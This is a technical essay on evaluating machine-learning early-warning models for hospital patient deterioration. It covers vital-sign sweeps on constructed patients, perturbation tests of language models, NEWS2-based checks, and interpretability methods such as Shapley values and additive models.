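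To construct patients, the team picked five seed records from real patients who survived and whose vital signs were roughly normal on average. They replaced one sign with 48 new hourly values scattered around a target, and repeated this for every whole-number target across the range in the database. Respiratory rate, for example, ran from 0 to 100 breaths a minute. Other constructed patients had two or six altered signs, or an altered level of consciousness. The team also used another three seeds to construct 12 patients who worsened gradually.

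Of the 177,507 constructed patients, 126,950 had six altered signs and only 7,075 had one. All of them came from eight real people, so the large total reflects how finely the team divided the ranges and is a poor measure of how varied the patients were.

The team labelled a constructed patient as a death if the altered signs stayed in a critical range, and marked a model correct if it alerted. They took the critical ranges from medical literature. Two doctors who co-wrote the study also estimated the risk of death for 18 of the patients.

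### One vital sign at a time

Pias and colleagues report that on the single-sign tests the logistic regression was correct 37.7% of the time, the LSTM 37.8% and the channel-wise LSTM 22.4%. These figures overstate how well the models recognized critical values, because each sweep also passed through the normal range, where a model was correct if it did not alert. The table compares the scores for each sign with the share of constructed patients outside the critical ranges, which is about what a program that never alerted would score. The scores for each sign come from Pias (2025), *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, a dissertation that includes the same study.

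| Vital sign | Outside critical ranges | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 12.9% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 13.0% |
| Temperature | 23.1% | 46.2% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Oxygen saturation | 9.9% | 38.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Systolic pressure | 25.4% | 25.4% | 35.2% | 30.0% |
| Diastolic pressure | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Glucose | 32.5% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
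| Average | 21.2% | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |

Systolic pressure was the only sign for which the channel-wise LSTM did noticeably better than a model that never alerts. No model did so for diastolic pressure or glucose. Averaged over the six signs, the logistic regression and the LSTM each caught about 20% of the critical cases when they raised no false alerts in the normal range, and the channel-wise LSTM caught about 1% under the same condition.

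The response curves show which abnormal values triggered alerts. The LSTM's predicted risk rose with fast breathing and low temperature, and it was the only one of the three models whose risk rose at both extremes of systolic pressure. Its predicted risk stayed low for slow breathing, fever and low oxygen saturation. The channel-wise LSTM gave an average risk of 0.05 for rapid breathing and at most 0.08 for temperatures below 34 °C, both well under the threshold. The logistic regression responded to low oxygen, high glucose and low diastolic pressure, but it responded to only one extreme of each sign.

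That last result follows from the form of the model. If one vital sign *x* changes and all the other inputs stay the same, the sum inside a logistic regression is

*z* = *b* + *wx*,

where *w* is the weight for that sign and *b* collects everything else. Each extra unit of *x* changes *z* by the same amount, *w*, and the predicted risk always rises with *z*. The response curve must therefore rise all the way or fall all the way. Suppose *w* is 0.1 for each breath a minute and the risk at 20 breaths is 12%. At 30 breaths the risk is 27%, as a clinician would expect, but at 8 breaths it is 4%, so a patient who has almost stopped breathing looks safer than one who is breathing normally.

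Using summary figures does not avoid the problem. When every reading in a series rises by one breath a minute, the mean, minimum and maximum also rise by one, so *z* still changes by a constant amount. A modeller can produce a U-shaped curve by adding an input such as the squared distance from a normal rate, or by giving each band of rates its own weight, which is effectively what NEWS2 does.

### Coma scores and the 66% figure

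The Glasgow Coma Scale adds scores for eye opening (1 to 4), verbal response (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6), so a fully conscious patient scores 15 and a deeply unconscious one scores 3. Pias and colleagues tested all 120 combinations on each seed, along with smaller sets that varied two components.

Both neural networks sometimes ranked patients in the wrong order. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with a total of 10 who opened their eyes and spoke normally but did not move, and 0.58 to one with a total of 12 who had some movement. It also gave risks near zero to 15 severe cases (totals of 8 or less). The LSTM rated a patient with a total of 7 much more likely to survive than one with a total of 9. The logistic regression gave every severe case a risk of at least 0.3.

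Some of these combinations almost never occur in real patients. The LSTM's case with a total of 7, for example, is a patient who holds a lucid conversation without opening their eyes or responding to pain. A model can't learn much about such a patient from records, but a sensible model still wouldn't predict lower risk as the components get worse. The logistic regression probably did well because risk consistently rises as the score falls, which suits its linear form. The scale also separates outcomes well in MIMIC-III, where the average total was 9.2 for patients who died and 12.3 for survivors.

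The coma-scale tests are the most likely source of the study's best-known number, the 66% of "the injuries" reported in the abstract as missed by the models. The abstract doesn't show how this figure was calculated. According to Pias, the LSTM and the channel-wise LSTM each scored 33.33% on these tests, and the logistic regression scored 100%. The two networks therefore missed two-thirds, which matches the abstract's figure, and the article uses "injury" for its coma-scale categories. If this is the source, the 66% excludes the logistic regression, which missed none, and doesn't cover the vital-sign tests. Both networks scored exactly one-third, which also suggests that the score was calculated from a few groups of cases rather than 970 separate ones.

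The 66% figure comes from artificial patients, and the study did not test a product in use at any hospital. It therefore does not support the claim in Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) that hospitals would miss 66% of critical injuries if they adopted today's models.

### Several signs and gradual decline

When all six signs moved into critical ranges together, the ranking of the models changed. Every patient in these tests was critical, so a program that never alerted would have scored zero.

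| Six signs altered | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All critically high | 0.2% | 22.5% | 40.1% |
| All critically low | 12.3% | 68.8% | 98.4% |
| Average | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |

The channel-wise LSTM had barely responded to single abnormal signs but did best in this test. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal signs give a network more clues. Making all six signs critically high lowered the logistic regression's predicted risk in every case. Thirteen of its 17 variables, including temperature, had negative weights, so raising the readings mostly lowered *z*. This is a serious fault even if the exact readings are implausible, because the model's error grows as the patient gets worse.

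The 12 deteriorating patients came from a different method, gradient ascent. The team started with a healthy record and calculated which small change would raise the LSTM's predicted risk fastest. They made that change, recalculated and repeated, which produced records where, for example, systolic pressure fell over the 48 hours. Nine patients had one worsening sign and three had three. The LSTM alerted on 8 of the 12, and the channel-wise LSTM and the logistic regression on 4 each. That makes 16 alerts out of a possible 36, which is the study's overall figure of 44%. (A table in Pias's dissertation gives higher rates for the two networks, but the article's case counts add up to 44%.)

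This result is weaker evidence about the models than the sweeps are. Gradient ascent moves a record towards the LSTM's own alert threshold so, as expected, the LSTM's average risk on the cases it detected was right at the threshold (0.22 or 0.23). The team tested the other two models on records fitted to the LSTM. The results do show that training was unstable, though. For one patient whose breathing sped up, three LSTMs trained on the same data from different random starting weights gave risks of 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06. The two doctors put that patient's risk at 0.85 and 0.60.

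### Looking for the cause

A flat response curve could mean that a network discards a vital sign early or that it represents the sign internally but gives it little weight in the final risk. To investigate, the team recorded the outputs of the 16 neurons in one layer of the LSTM, scaled from 0 to 1. They averaged each neuron's output over the normal range and over each critical range, then averaged the absolute difference between the normal and critical values across the 16 neurons.

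The average difference was 0.16 between normal and low temperatures but 0.01 between normal and high ones. For respiratory rate, it was 0.14 on the high side and 0.01 on the low side. Differences for glucose and diastolic pressure were between 0.01 and 0.04. The pattern matches the response curves, which suggests that fever and slow breathing had little effect on this layer. However, the measure is crude, because if one neuron changed by 0.16 and the other 15 stayed the same, the average would be 0.01. Nobody has established what value counts as an adequate response.

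The team also tested a transformer, a type of network that processes all the hours together. It responded more strongly than the LSTM to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature. Its curve for systolic pressure was U-shaped, although the rise at the low end was weak. It did not respond to slow breathing or fever, and its predictions fluctuated widely when the team trained it on eICU. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most signs but not to very fast breathing. The boosted trees barely responded. This matters because eCARTv5 also uses boosted trees, though with far more data.

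Deaths are rare in the training data, so the team tried giving them more weight. Two resampling methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, generated artificial examples of patients who died until deaths and survivals were about equally common. Reweighting penalized errors on deaths about six times as heavily as errors on survivors. Neither resampling nor reweighting reliably helped. AdaSyn improved the LSTM's response to high systolic pressure but worsened its other responses, and SMOTE left the predicted risk low for critically high readings.

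Pias and colleagues explain that these methods reuse the deaths already in the data, whose readings cover a limited range. SMOTE, for example, creates new patients by blending existing ones, so it can't produce a respiratory rate lower than any in the records. Duplicating the patients who died in MIMIC-III also teaches a model very little about the extremes, because they looked much like the survivors on individual vital signs. Those who died had an average respiratory rate of 20.4, against 21.1 for survivors, and an average temperature of 36.88 °C, against 36.95 °C.

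### Are the test cases fair?

The accuracy figures depend on labelling every patient with a sustained critical reading as a death, which is too strict for single signs. One critical sign scores at most 3 points on NEWS2, which calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor. Some readings the study treats as critical score less. A respiratory rate of 10 scores 1 point, a systolic pressure of 180 scores none, and NEWS2 does not use diastolic pressure or glucose. A model was marked correct if it predicted a risk of at least 22%, which is more lenient than the labels, but the true risk for a patient whose only abnormality is a systolic pressure of 180 could easily be lower than that.

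The seed records contradict the study's labels for diastolic pressure, which treat values up to 60 mmHg as critically low. Three of the five seeds had average diastolic pressures of 55 or 56 mmHg, and all three patients survived. The average across the whole database was 61 mmHg. A model that does not alert at 55 mmHg may simply have learned from records like these.

The same problem affects a second part of the study, on five-year survival from cancer. The team labelled constructed breast cancer patients as deaths if they had a tumour of any size, including tumours under 20 mm. Every patient in the source database had breast cancer, and 87% survived. The neural network scored 0% on the tumour-size cases because it always predicted survival, which is probably right for a small tumour with no other bad signs. It also predicted survival for very large tumours, which is more worrying. It did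 well when the tumour, the lymph nodes and the cancer's grade were all at their worst, predicting death for 90% of the patients constructed from survivors' records.

Many of the constructed patients in intensive care could not exist. A patient with a mean respiratory rate of 0 for 48 hours would be dead, and 40% of the respiratory rates tested were above 60. Each value counted equally in the accuracy figures, however implausible it was. Pias and colleagues measured how far the constructed patients were from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. The distance was 33.4 for the six-sign patients and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. These distances average over signs with different units, so only the comparison between them is informative.

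The models were research benchmarks. The LSTM had 7,569 weights and trained on about 15,000 stays, whereas eCARTv5 trained on more than 900,000 admissions. A poor result for the LSTM doesn't show that a hospital's product has the same fault, but it is a good reason to run the same test on that product.

Pias and colleagues accept that unfamiliar data make poor performance "somewhat expected", but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because real patients could have the conditions these cases represent. They propose using simple rules to catch obvious emergencies before a record reaches the model, or detecting records that differ too much from the training data, but warn that strict detection could leave staff with too many cases to check. In later work, Pias built medical rules into training and reported better detection of very high glucose.

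Their reply is convincing for a respiratory rate of 7 or an oxygen saturation of 85%, which do occur on wards, but not for a respiratory rate of 95 lasting two days. The doctors' estimates partly support the reply. Their estimates of the risk of death averaged above the 22% threshold for each of the 18 patients they reviewed, so an alert was reasonable each time even though death was far from certain. For one constructed patient with a blood pressure of 52/48, a pulse of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%, the doctors estimated the risk of death at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM estimated it at 8%.

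The response curves are stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because their shapes do not depend on the labels. Predicted risk should be higher at an oxygen saturation of 85% than at 97%, whether or not a particular patient would die. The two LSTMs' weak response to low oxygen is therefore a fault under any reasonable labelling, as is the fall in the logistic regression's predicted risk when six signs are critically high.

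### A similar test of language models

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to eight large language models, which predicted death in hospital from admission notes without training on the task. They took 1,001 real notes from MIMIC-IV and changed one item at a time, either a vital sign or the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, to make 166,731 altered versions. They grouped each vital sign into bands by severity, and their respiratory rate bands have the same boundaries as those in NEWS2.

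Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether predicted risk moved in the right direction, rather than labelling patients as deaths. The risk should rise when a vital sign is changed to a more severe band and fall when it is changed to a milder one. With the full notes, the predictions moved in the right direction 67.1% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. With short templates containing only the variables under test, the average was 87.9%. They suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Another possible reason is that the rest of the note still describes the original patient, so a note might report a temperature of 40 °C and also describe the patient as having no fever.

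Overall accuracy was a poor guide to these responses. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, classified 82% of the full notes correctly, but its predictions moved in the right direction only 54.8% of the time. Phi4-14B's average predicted risk rose steadily with severity across all the bands, yet 27% of its individual predictions moved the wrong way. A hospital should therefore check response curves for individual patients as well as the average curve.

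These language models are from 2024 and 2025, and none was an early-warning product, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The scoring also treated very high and very low values as equally severe. It put a systolic pressure of 140 in the most severe band, although NEWS2 gives it no points, so a model that rated that pressure as less severe could have been right.

### A test built on NEWS2

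NEWS2 can supply the expected directions without labelling anyone as a death. It also has limits that staff already know about. A hospital could take a few hundred records from its own wards, including sick patients as well as healthy ones, and run the learned model on altered copies of each. The test has four parts:

1. Sweep each vital sign across its NEWS2 bands and check that the predicted risk rises as the sign moves away from normal.
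2. Where NEWS2 gives points at both extremes, check that the risk is higher at each extreme than in the middle.
3. Add abnormalities one at a time and check that the risk does not fall.
4. Look for sudden jumps, especially at the edges of the bands.

Varying respiratory rate from 6 to 35 breaths a minute covers all five NEWS2 bands and needs only 30 versions of each record. One example is the patient whose NEWS2 total was 7, with 2 of the points coming from a respiratory rate of 22. The other readings contribute 5 points in every version. The risks in the last column of the table come from an invented model.

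| Respiratory rate | Points for rate | NEWS2 total | Invented model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 5 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 4.0% |
| 21 | 2 | 7 | 4.3% |
| 24 | 2 | 7 | 5.5% |
| 25 | 3 | 8 | 6.0% |
| 30 | 3 | 8 | 9.0% |
| 35 | 3 | 8 | 9.1% |

When breathing slows from 16 to 6 breaths per minute, the model's predicted risk wrongly falls from 3.0% to 1.9%, while the NEWS2 total rises from 5 to 8. Very slow breathing can be a sign of an opioid overdose, so a nurse who trusted this model could be falsely reassured about a patient in immediate danger. Several of the models that Pias and colleagues tested also failed to flag slow breathing.

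The model may handle the step from 20 to 21 breaths a minute better than NEWS2 does. A nurse could easily miscount by one breath, but that breath raises the NEWS2 total from 5 to 7 and changes the required response from an urgent review to an emergency assessment. The model's predicted risk rises only from 4.0% to 4.3%. It also keeps rising between 25 and 30 breaths, where NEWS2 already gives its maximum of 3 points for breathing rate. Boosted trees always give a flat curve beyond their outermost split, so the flat stretch from 30 to 35 breaths needs a closer look. It might reflect the true risk, or the model might have had too few patients with such fast breathing to learn from.

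A model can rank some patients differently from NEWS2 without being wrong. NEWS2 gives 1 point for a respiratory rate of 10 breaths a minute and 2 points for a rate of 22, but a committee chose those weights, and a learned model could reasonably reverse the order. Rating 8 breaths a minute as safer than 16 in an otherwise identical patient would be a fault, unless something else in the record explained the slow rate.

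Abnormalities can be added one at a time, starting from a version of the same patient in which every reading is normal. The five abnormal readings to add are the respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, pulse and temperature. Each can be normal or abnormal, which makes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the patient. These contain 80 pairs that differ by a single abnormality, and adding that abnormality raises the NEWS2 total in all 80. If it lowers the learned model's risk in any pair, the reason should be investigated. This check could expose a fault like the logistic regression's falling risk in the six-sign test, without using impossible readings.

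A smaller rise than NEWS2 gives may be an improvement, for example when a fever already explains a fast pulse.

Jumps in a model's output are suspicious because a small change in a reading should rarely cause a large change in risk. A jump exactly at a NEWS2 boundary is especially suspicious if the training records came from a hospital that used the score. Staff there would have escalated care when a total reached 5 or 7, and some of those patients would have gone to intensive care. A model trained to predict such transfers could learn the hospital's response to the score and reproduce its boundaries. Limiting how quickly the output can change would remove the jumps, but Pias and colleagues warn that this could also make a model less sensitive to real changes in a patient's condition.

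### Keeping the patients realistic

Even a modest sweep can produce impossible records if the model uses inputs derived from the altered sign. One of eCARTv5's inputs is the highest respiratory rate in the previous 24 hours. If a tester raises the current rate to 30 but leaves that maximum at 22, the record is impossible. The tester has to change the underlying readings and recalculate every summary from them. Pias and colleagues' method raises a related problem. It wrote a new value for every hour, but nurses may take a temperature much less often. Their logistic regression used the number of measurements as an input, so unless they kept that number unchanged, the extra measurements could have caused part of the model's response.

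Some vital signs also vary together. A systolic pressure of 85 with a diastolic pressure of 90 is impossible by definition, so a test that varies one has to adjust the other. Other combinations may only be unusual, so a clinician can review a sample of the constructed patients and reject any who could not exist. The tester should report how many real observations lie near each point on the curve. A strange prediction at a respiratory rate of 7 is still a fault even if the hospital has only 12 such observations, but the scarcity helps explain it and suggests that a fixed rule would be safer there.

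Real outcomes can help decide whether a departure from NEWS2 is a fault or an improvement. If the learned model gives a low risk to patients with a systolic pressure of 95, the hospital can look up similar patients and count how many deteriorated. Clinicians then have to judge whether those who stayed well were at low risk or stayed well because staff treated them quickly. When the established clinical view is that risk rises, as with very slow breathing or low oxygen saturation on scale 1, the hospital should treat a flat or falling curve as a fault until someone explains it.

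The hospital should fix its criteria before running the test, including how large a fall or jump counts as a failure. Otherwise it could easily excuse each odd result as something the model captures and NEWS2 leaves out. A model can also pass every part of the test and still depend heavily on whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, because the sweep keeps the orders the same in every copy of a patient's record.

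## Looking inside the model

Researchers inspect the model itself to find out how much a prediction depends on inputs that a sweep leaves unchanged, such as test orders. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, software estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project fitted models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project still decided against using the neural networks on patients.

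Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The effect of treatment hid the danger they faced without it. A doctor who sent a patient with asthma home because of a low predicted risk would be withholding the care that had made the risk low.

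The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive care and so looked low-risk in the records. The project went ahead with logistic regression. It too had given asthma a negative weight, but the team could see the weight and change it.

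### Curves a clinician can read

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.9% died, and fitted a generalised additive model. Such a model has the form

*z* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where each *f* is a curve for one input and the formula used in logistic regression converts *z* to a risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. NEWS2 is additive too, with a staircase of whole points for each vital sign. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5 °C added at least 1 to *z*, which would take a patient from the average risk of 11% to about 25%.

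The full model also had ten terms that each depended on a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not reduce its performance on these data. The same method matched the best alternative on a hospital readmission task, but it produced a model with more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully.

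The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A modeller can set such a term to zero or redraw it without refitting the others. The right value for asthma has to come from clinical knowledge, because too few asthma patients in the records went without intensive treatment to estimate it. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the usual care, but not for treatment decisions.

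Software can also set the bands of a points score. In *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS)* (2014), Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues fitted a separate decision tree to each vital sign, using 198,755 sets of observations from a hospital in Portsmouth. Each tree split the readings into ranges with different rates of death within 24 hours. The average rate was about 1%. A range scored 0 if its rate was below the average, 1 if it was up to twice the average, 2 if up to three times and 3 if higher. The table compares the results with NEWS2 and the pneumonia curves.

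| Measurement | NEWS2: no points | Badriyah and colleagues: no points | Caruana and colleagues: low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 18 or below | 20–28, or not recorded |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38 | 36.5–37.1 | 36–40 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 47–89 | No readings between 40 and 120 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 117–272 | Not an input |

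The software's bands are close to those of NEWS2 except at the extremes. They give no points for slow breathing, however slow, or for a systolic pressure of 250. Badriyah and colleagues think this is most likely because such readings were rare. None of the patients colder than 32.1 °C died within the window, so the scoring rule gave that range 0 points, and the team changed it to 3 by hand. The software's score still had an AUROC of 0.877 for death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care, compared with 0.873 for the original NEWS. A score can therefore have a good AUROC even if it gives no points for slow breathing. Badriyah and colleagues describe their result as independent validation of NEWS, but the developers of the score on which NEWS was based had used the same database.

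The pneumonia curves differ more from NEWS2, partly because they show risk relative to other pneumonia patients, many of whom presumably breathe fast. They also reflect how staff recorded the data. For 91% of patients, the pulse was entered as 0, meaning normal or not measured, and the curve between 40 and 120 beats a minute is based on no readings. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, so some clinical judgment is visible in that curve.

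### Splitting one prediction among its inputs

Neural networks and boosted trees don't have a separate curve for each input. To explain their predictions, researchers often use Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The usual implementation, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Since the change can depend on which inputs came first, an input's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over every possible order.

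Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 4%. The prediction rises to 6% if the model is given only a patient's fast pulse, to 8% if given only their low blood pressure, and to 20% if given both.

| Order | Change from pulse | Change from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | +2 (4% to 6%) | +14 (6% to 20%) |
| Blood pressure first | +12 (8% to 20%) | +4 (4% to 8%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | +7 | +9 |

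The two values add to 16 percentage points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average. Ten of those points appear only when both signs are abnormal, and the method splits them equally. A nurse who saw "pulse +7" on a screen would not know that a fast pulse alone adds only 2 points. In a score that adds points for each input, such as NEWS2, the order of the inputs makes no difference, and an input's Shapley value is the patient's points for it minus the average patient's points.

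Until an input is revealed, the software has to fill in for it, commonly by substituting values from other patients and averaging the predictions. This can produce impossible combinations, such as one patient's systolic pressure with another's higher diastolic pressure, so an explanation can depend partly on the model's predictions for patients who could not exist.

To rank inputs for a whole model, researchers usually ignore the sign of each Shapley value and average its size over many patients.

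### What deterioration models rank highly

*Improved Sensitivity For Detection Of Clinical Deterioration* (Greenberg, Huberts and colleagues, 2024) used Shapley values to compare a learned model with Between the Flags, the rule-based system in New South Wales, Australia. Between the Flags prompts a clinical review when a vital sign is in its yellow zone and an emergency call when one is in its red zone, without adding up points. The learned model used boosted trees with 125 inputs. One version predicted death within 24 hours, and another predicted unplanned transfer to intensive care.

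At about the same specificity as the yellow zone (88%), the death version had a sensitivity of 82.5%, compared with 40.1% for Between the Flags. At the red zone's specificity (98%), the transfer version had a sensitivity of 34.4%, compared with 23.6%. The team calculated the Between the Flags alerts from stored readings. On a ward, staff can also adjust the thresholds for a patient or call for help because they are worried, so the comparison doesn't cover the whole system.

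The ten highest-ranked inputs across the two versions were age, the ratio of oxygen saturation to the oxygen supplied, respiratory rate, white cell count, lactate, the ratio of pulse to systolic pressure, albumin, oxygen saturation, urea and pulse. Greenberg and colleagues point out that Between the Flags includes only three of them. This count understates the model's overlap with clinical scores, because both ratios combine measurements that nurses already take for NEWS2. Counting the ratios, five of the ten inputs use information from a NEWS2 chart, and the other five are age and four blood tests. However, NEWS2 records only whether a patient is receiving oxygen, not how much. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* (2022) cites evidence that including the percentage of oxygen makes scores more accurate, which may help explain why the oxygen ratio ranks high.

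Greenberg and colleagues also refitted the model with progressively more inputs. The table gives the AUROCs, with the original NEWS for comparison.

| Inputs | Death | Transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 0.798 | 0.736 |
| Vital signs only | 0.867 | 0.699 |
| Plus demographics and blood tests | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| Plus ratios | 0.921 | 0.810 |
| Plus trends | 0.926 | 0.844 |

More than half of the improvement over NEWS in predicting death came from fitting new weights to vital signs. For transfers, the version with only vital signs did worse than NEWS, so the whole improvement depended on the other inputs.

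Vital signs also rank highest in other recent models. Churpek and colleagues ranked eCARTv5's inputs by how much the trees' splits on them improved the fit. *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* (Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues, 2026) studied a Toronto hospital for patients recovering after acute care and defined deterioration as being sent to an emergency department. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) predicted death in hospital from the first hour of data on 10,000 emergency patients in the MIMIC-IV database.

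| Study | Inputs ranked highly | How many NEWS2 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Churpek and colleagues | Highest respiratory rate, oxygen supplied, lowest systolic pressure, pulse | All four |
| Greenberg and colleagues | The ten listed above | Five of ten, counting the ratios |
| Kauffman and colleagues | Pulse, respiratory rate, body mass index, systolic and diastolic pressure, antibacterials taken at home, oxygen saturation, antifungals | Four of eight |
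| Solaiman and colleagues | Oxygen supplied, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, consciousness, systolic pressure | All five |

Respiratory rate appears in every row, as a clinician would hope. The order of the inputs is less meaningful, because the studies measured importance differently. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) ranks inputs by odds ratio and by Shapley value. The top five by odds ratio included three nursing assessments and the use of bronchodilators, which open the airways. The top two by Shapley value for predictions 24 hours ahead were oxygen saturation and respiratory rate, followed by three nursing assessments.

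### Why a plausible list is weak evidence

A variable can rank high even if the model responds to it in the wrong direction. Age is on Greenberg and colleagues' list, but being over 85 raised the predicted risk of death and lowered the predicted risk of transfer to intensive care. They attribute the lower transfer risk to older patients for whom intensive care was not appropriate, whom they could not exclude because they lacked data on palliative care. A ward that used the transfer version to decide whom to watch would wrongly give its oldest patients lower priority, the same mistake as in the asthma example.

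One of the study's examples may be affected. An elderly patient had a systolic pressure of 86, which is in the red zone, but the transfer version predicted a low risk, and the patient neither died nor went to intensive care. The published explanation omits age to protect the patient's identity, so readers can't tell how much the patient's age contributed to the low prediction. The tests on constructed patients also showed that a high rank doesn't guarantee a strong response at dangerous values.

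Shapley values divide credit among correlated inputs, which can hide the influence of clinical judgment. In the earlier lactate example, an order raises the predicted risk from 10% to 47%, so its Shapley value is 37 percentage points. Suppose instead that staff always order five tests together and the model relies equally on all five orders. Each order then gets about 7 points. A respiratory rate worth 10 points would rank first, although the doctor's decision to order the tests contributed almost four times as much.

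Ablation (removing an input and refitting the model) has the same weakness. Removing one of the five orders would leave the AUROC at 0.85 because the other four carry the same information, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on the doctor's judgment. To measure that dependence, the tester would have to remove every trace of the judgment at once, and those traces are hard to list in a real record.

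The Toronto study shows that a plausible ranking of inputs can leave out much of the information behind a model's predictions. Kauffman and colleagues describe the patterns behind their model's main inputs as "remarkably physiologic". Predicted risk rose most steeply between 20 and 25 breaths a minute, close to where NEWS2 begins to give points, and between 95 and 110 heartbeats a minute. But removing pulse, respiratory rate, body mass index and diastolic pressure reduced the AUROC only from 0.840 to 0.795, and a model with those four alone reached 0.742. The remaining inputs included medications prescribed on the day of discharge. For a patient sent to an emergency department, that was also the day of the outcome, so some prescriptions may have been responses to the deterioration.

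The Toronto model also relied heavily on patients who had been discharged more than once. Removing them lowered the AUROC to 0.769, while removing the same number of discharges at random left it at 0.833. The ranking and the curves don't show this reliance. Kauffman and colleagues say that their associations can't separate clinicians' reactions to abnormal vital signs from deterioration itself.

As a check, they tested each of the 20 top inputs alone and found that the four main ones were associated with the outcome in the same direction as in the model. This shows that the model matches the records, but asthma would have passed the same check in the pneumonia data. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model doesn't establish what happens in the body.

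A model's list of important inputs can look plausible even when there is leakage. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction*, Muşat, Bunea and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with sepsis at a Bucharest hospital would die, with an AUROC of 0.920. The highly ranked inputs included urea, platelets and respiratory disease, and they call the model's approach "clinically coherent". However, each laboratory input was an average over the whole stay, which nobody can calculate until the stay is over. For patients who died, the average could include results from their last hours. The list doesn't reveal this leak, because urea and platelets would be sensible inputs whenever they were measured.

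Ablation results also need checking. Solaiman and colleagues' boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.750 with vital signs, consciousness and oxygen as inputs. Removing any one of five vital signs cut it to between 0.586 and 0.599, yet respiratory rate alone reached 0.602. No single sign is likely to matter that much, so the reduced versions had probably also lost the consciousness and oxygen inputs. They conclude that respiratory and oxygen measures matter most, but the AUROCs after removing different signs varied about as much as results vary between random splits of the data.

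The ranking of inputs also depends on the patients. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (2026) found that every component except oxygen saturation contributed differently in patients aged 87 or over than in those aged 80 to 86. A hospital with older patients could get a different ranking from the same inputs.

An implausible entry is more informative than a plausible one. When one leaky model relied on the code for a superficial eye injury to predict death, its readers had an immediate reason to investigate. Inspection is therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out, and it mainly reveals faults that a clinician can recognise. Asthma, for example, stood out because doctors know it is dangerous in patients with pneumonia.

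### Forcing risk to rise

Developers can also prevent some faults when they fit the model. *Monotonic Constraints*, from the documentation for the widely used boosted-tree program XGBoost, explains how to ensure that predicted risk never falls, or never rises, as a chosen input increases and the others stay fixed. Caruana's slides use the same idea to repair the pneumonia model's age curve, which dropped implausibly after age 100, where there were very few patients.

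A one-way constraint suits consciousness and, on scale 1, oxygen saturation. For respiratory rate, pulse, temperature or systolic pressure, it would recreate the one-directional fault of plain logistic regression. The developer can avoid this by splitting the sign into two inputs:

low = max(0, 12 − rate) and high = max(0, rate − 20).

Respiratory rate can be split into two inputs, "low" for the number of breaths a minute below 12 and "high" for the number above 20. At 8 breaths a minute, "low" is 4 and "high" is 0; at 25, "low" is 0 and "high" is 5. If the developer requires that predicted risk never fall as either input rises, the risk curve can rise on both sides of the 12 to 20 range. The developer must treat every related input the same way, including the highest and lowest rates of the past day, or the model could still learn the wrong direction from those.

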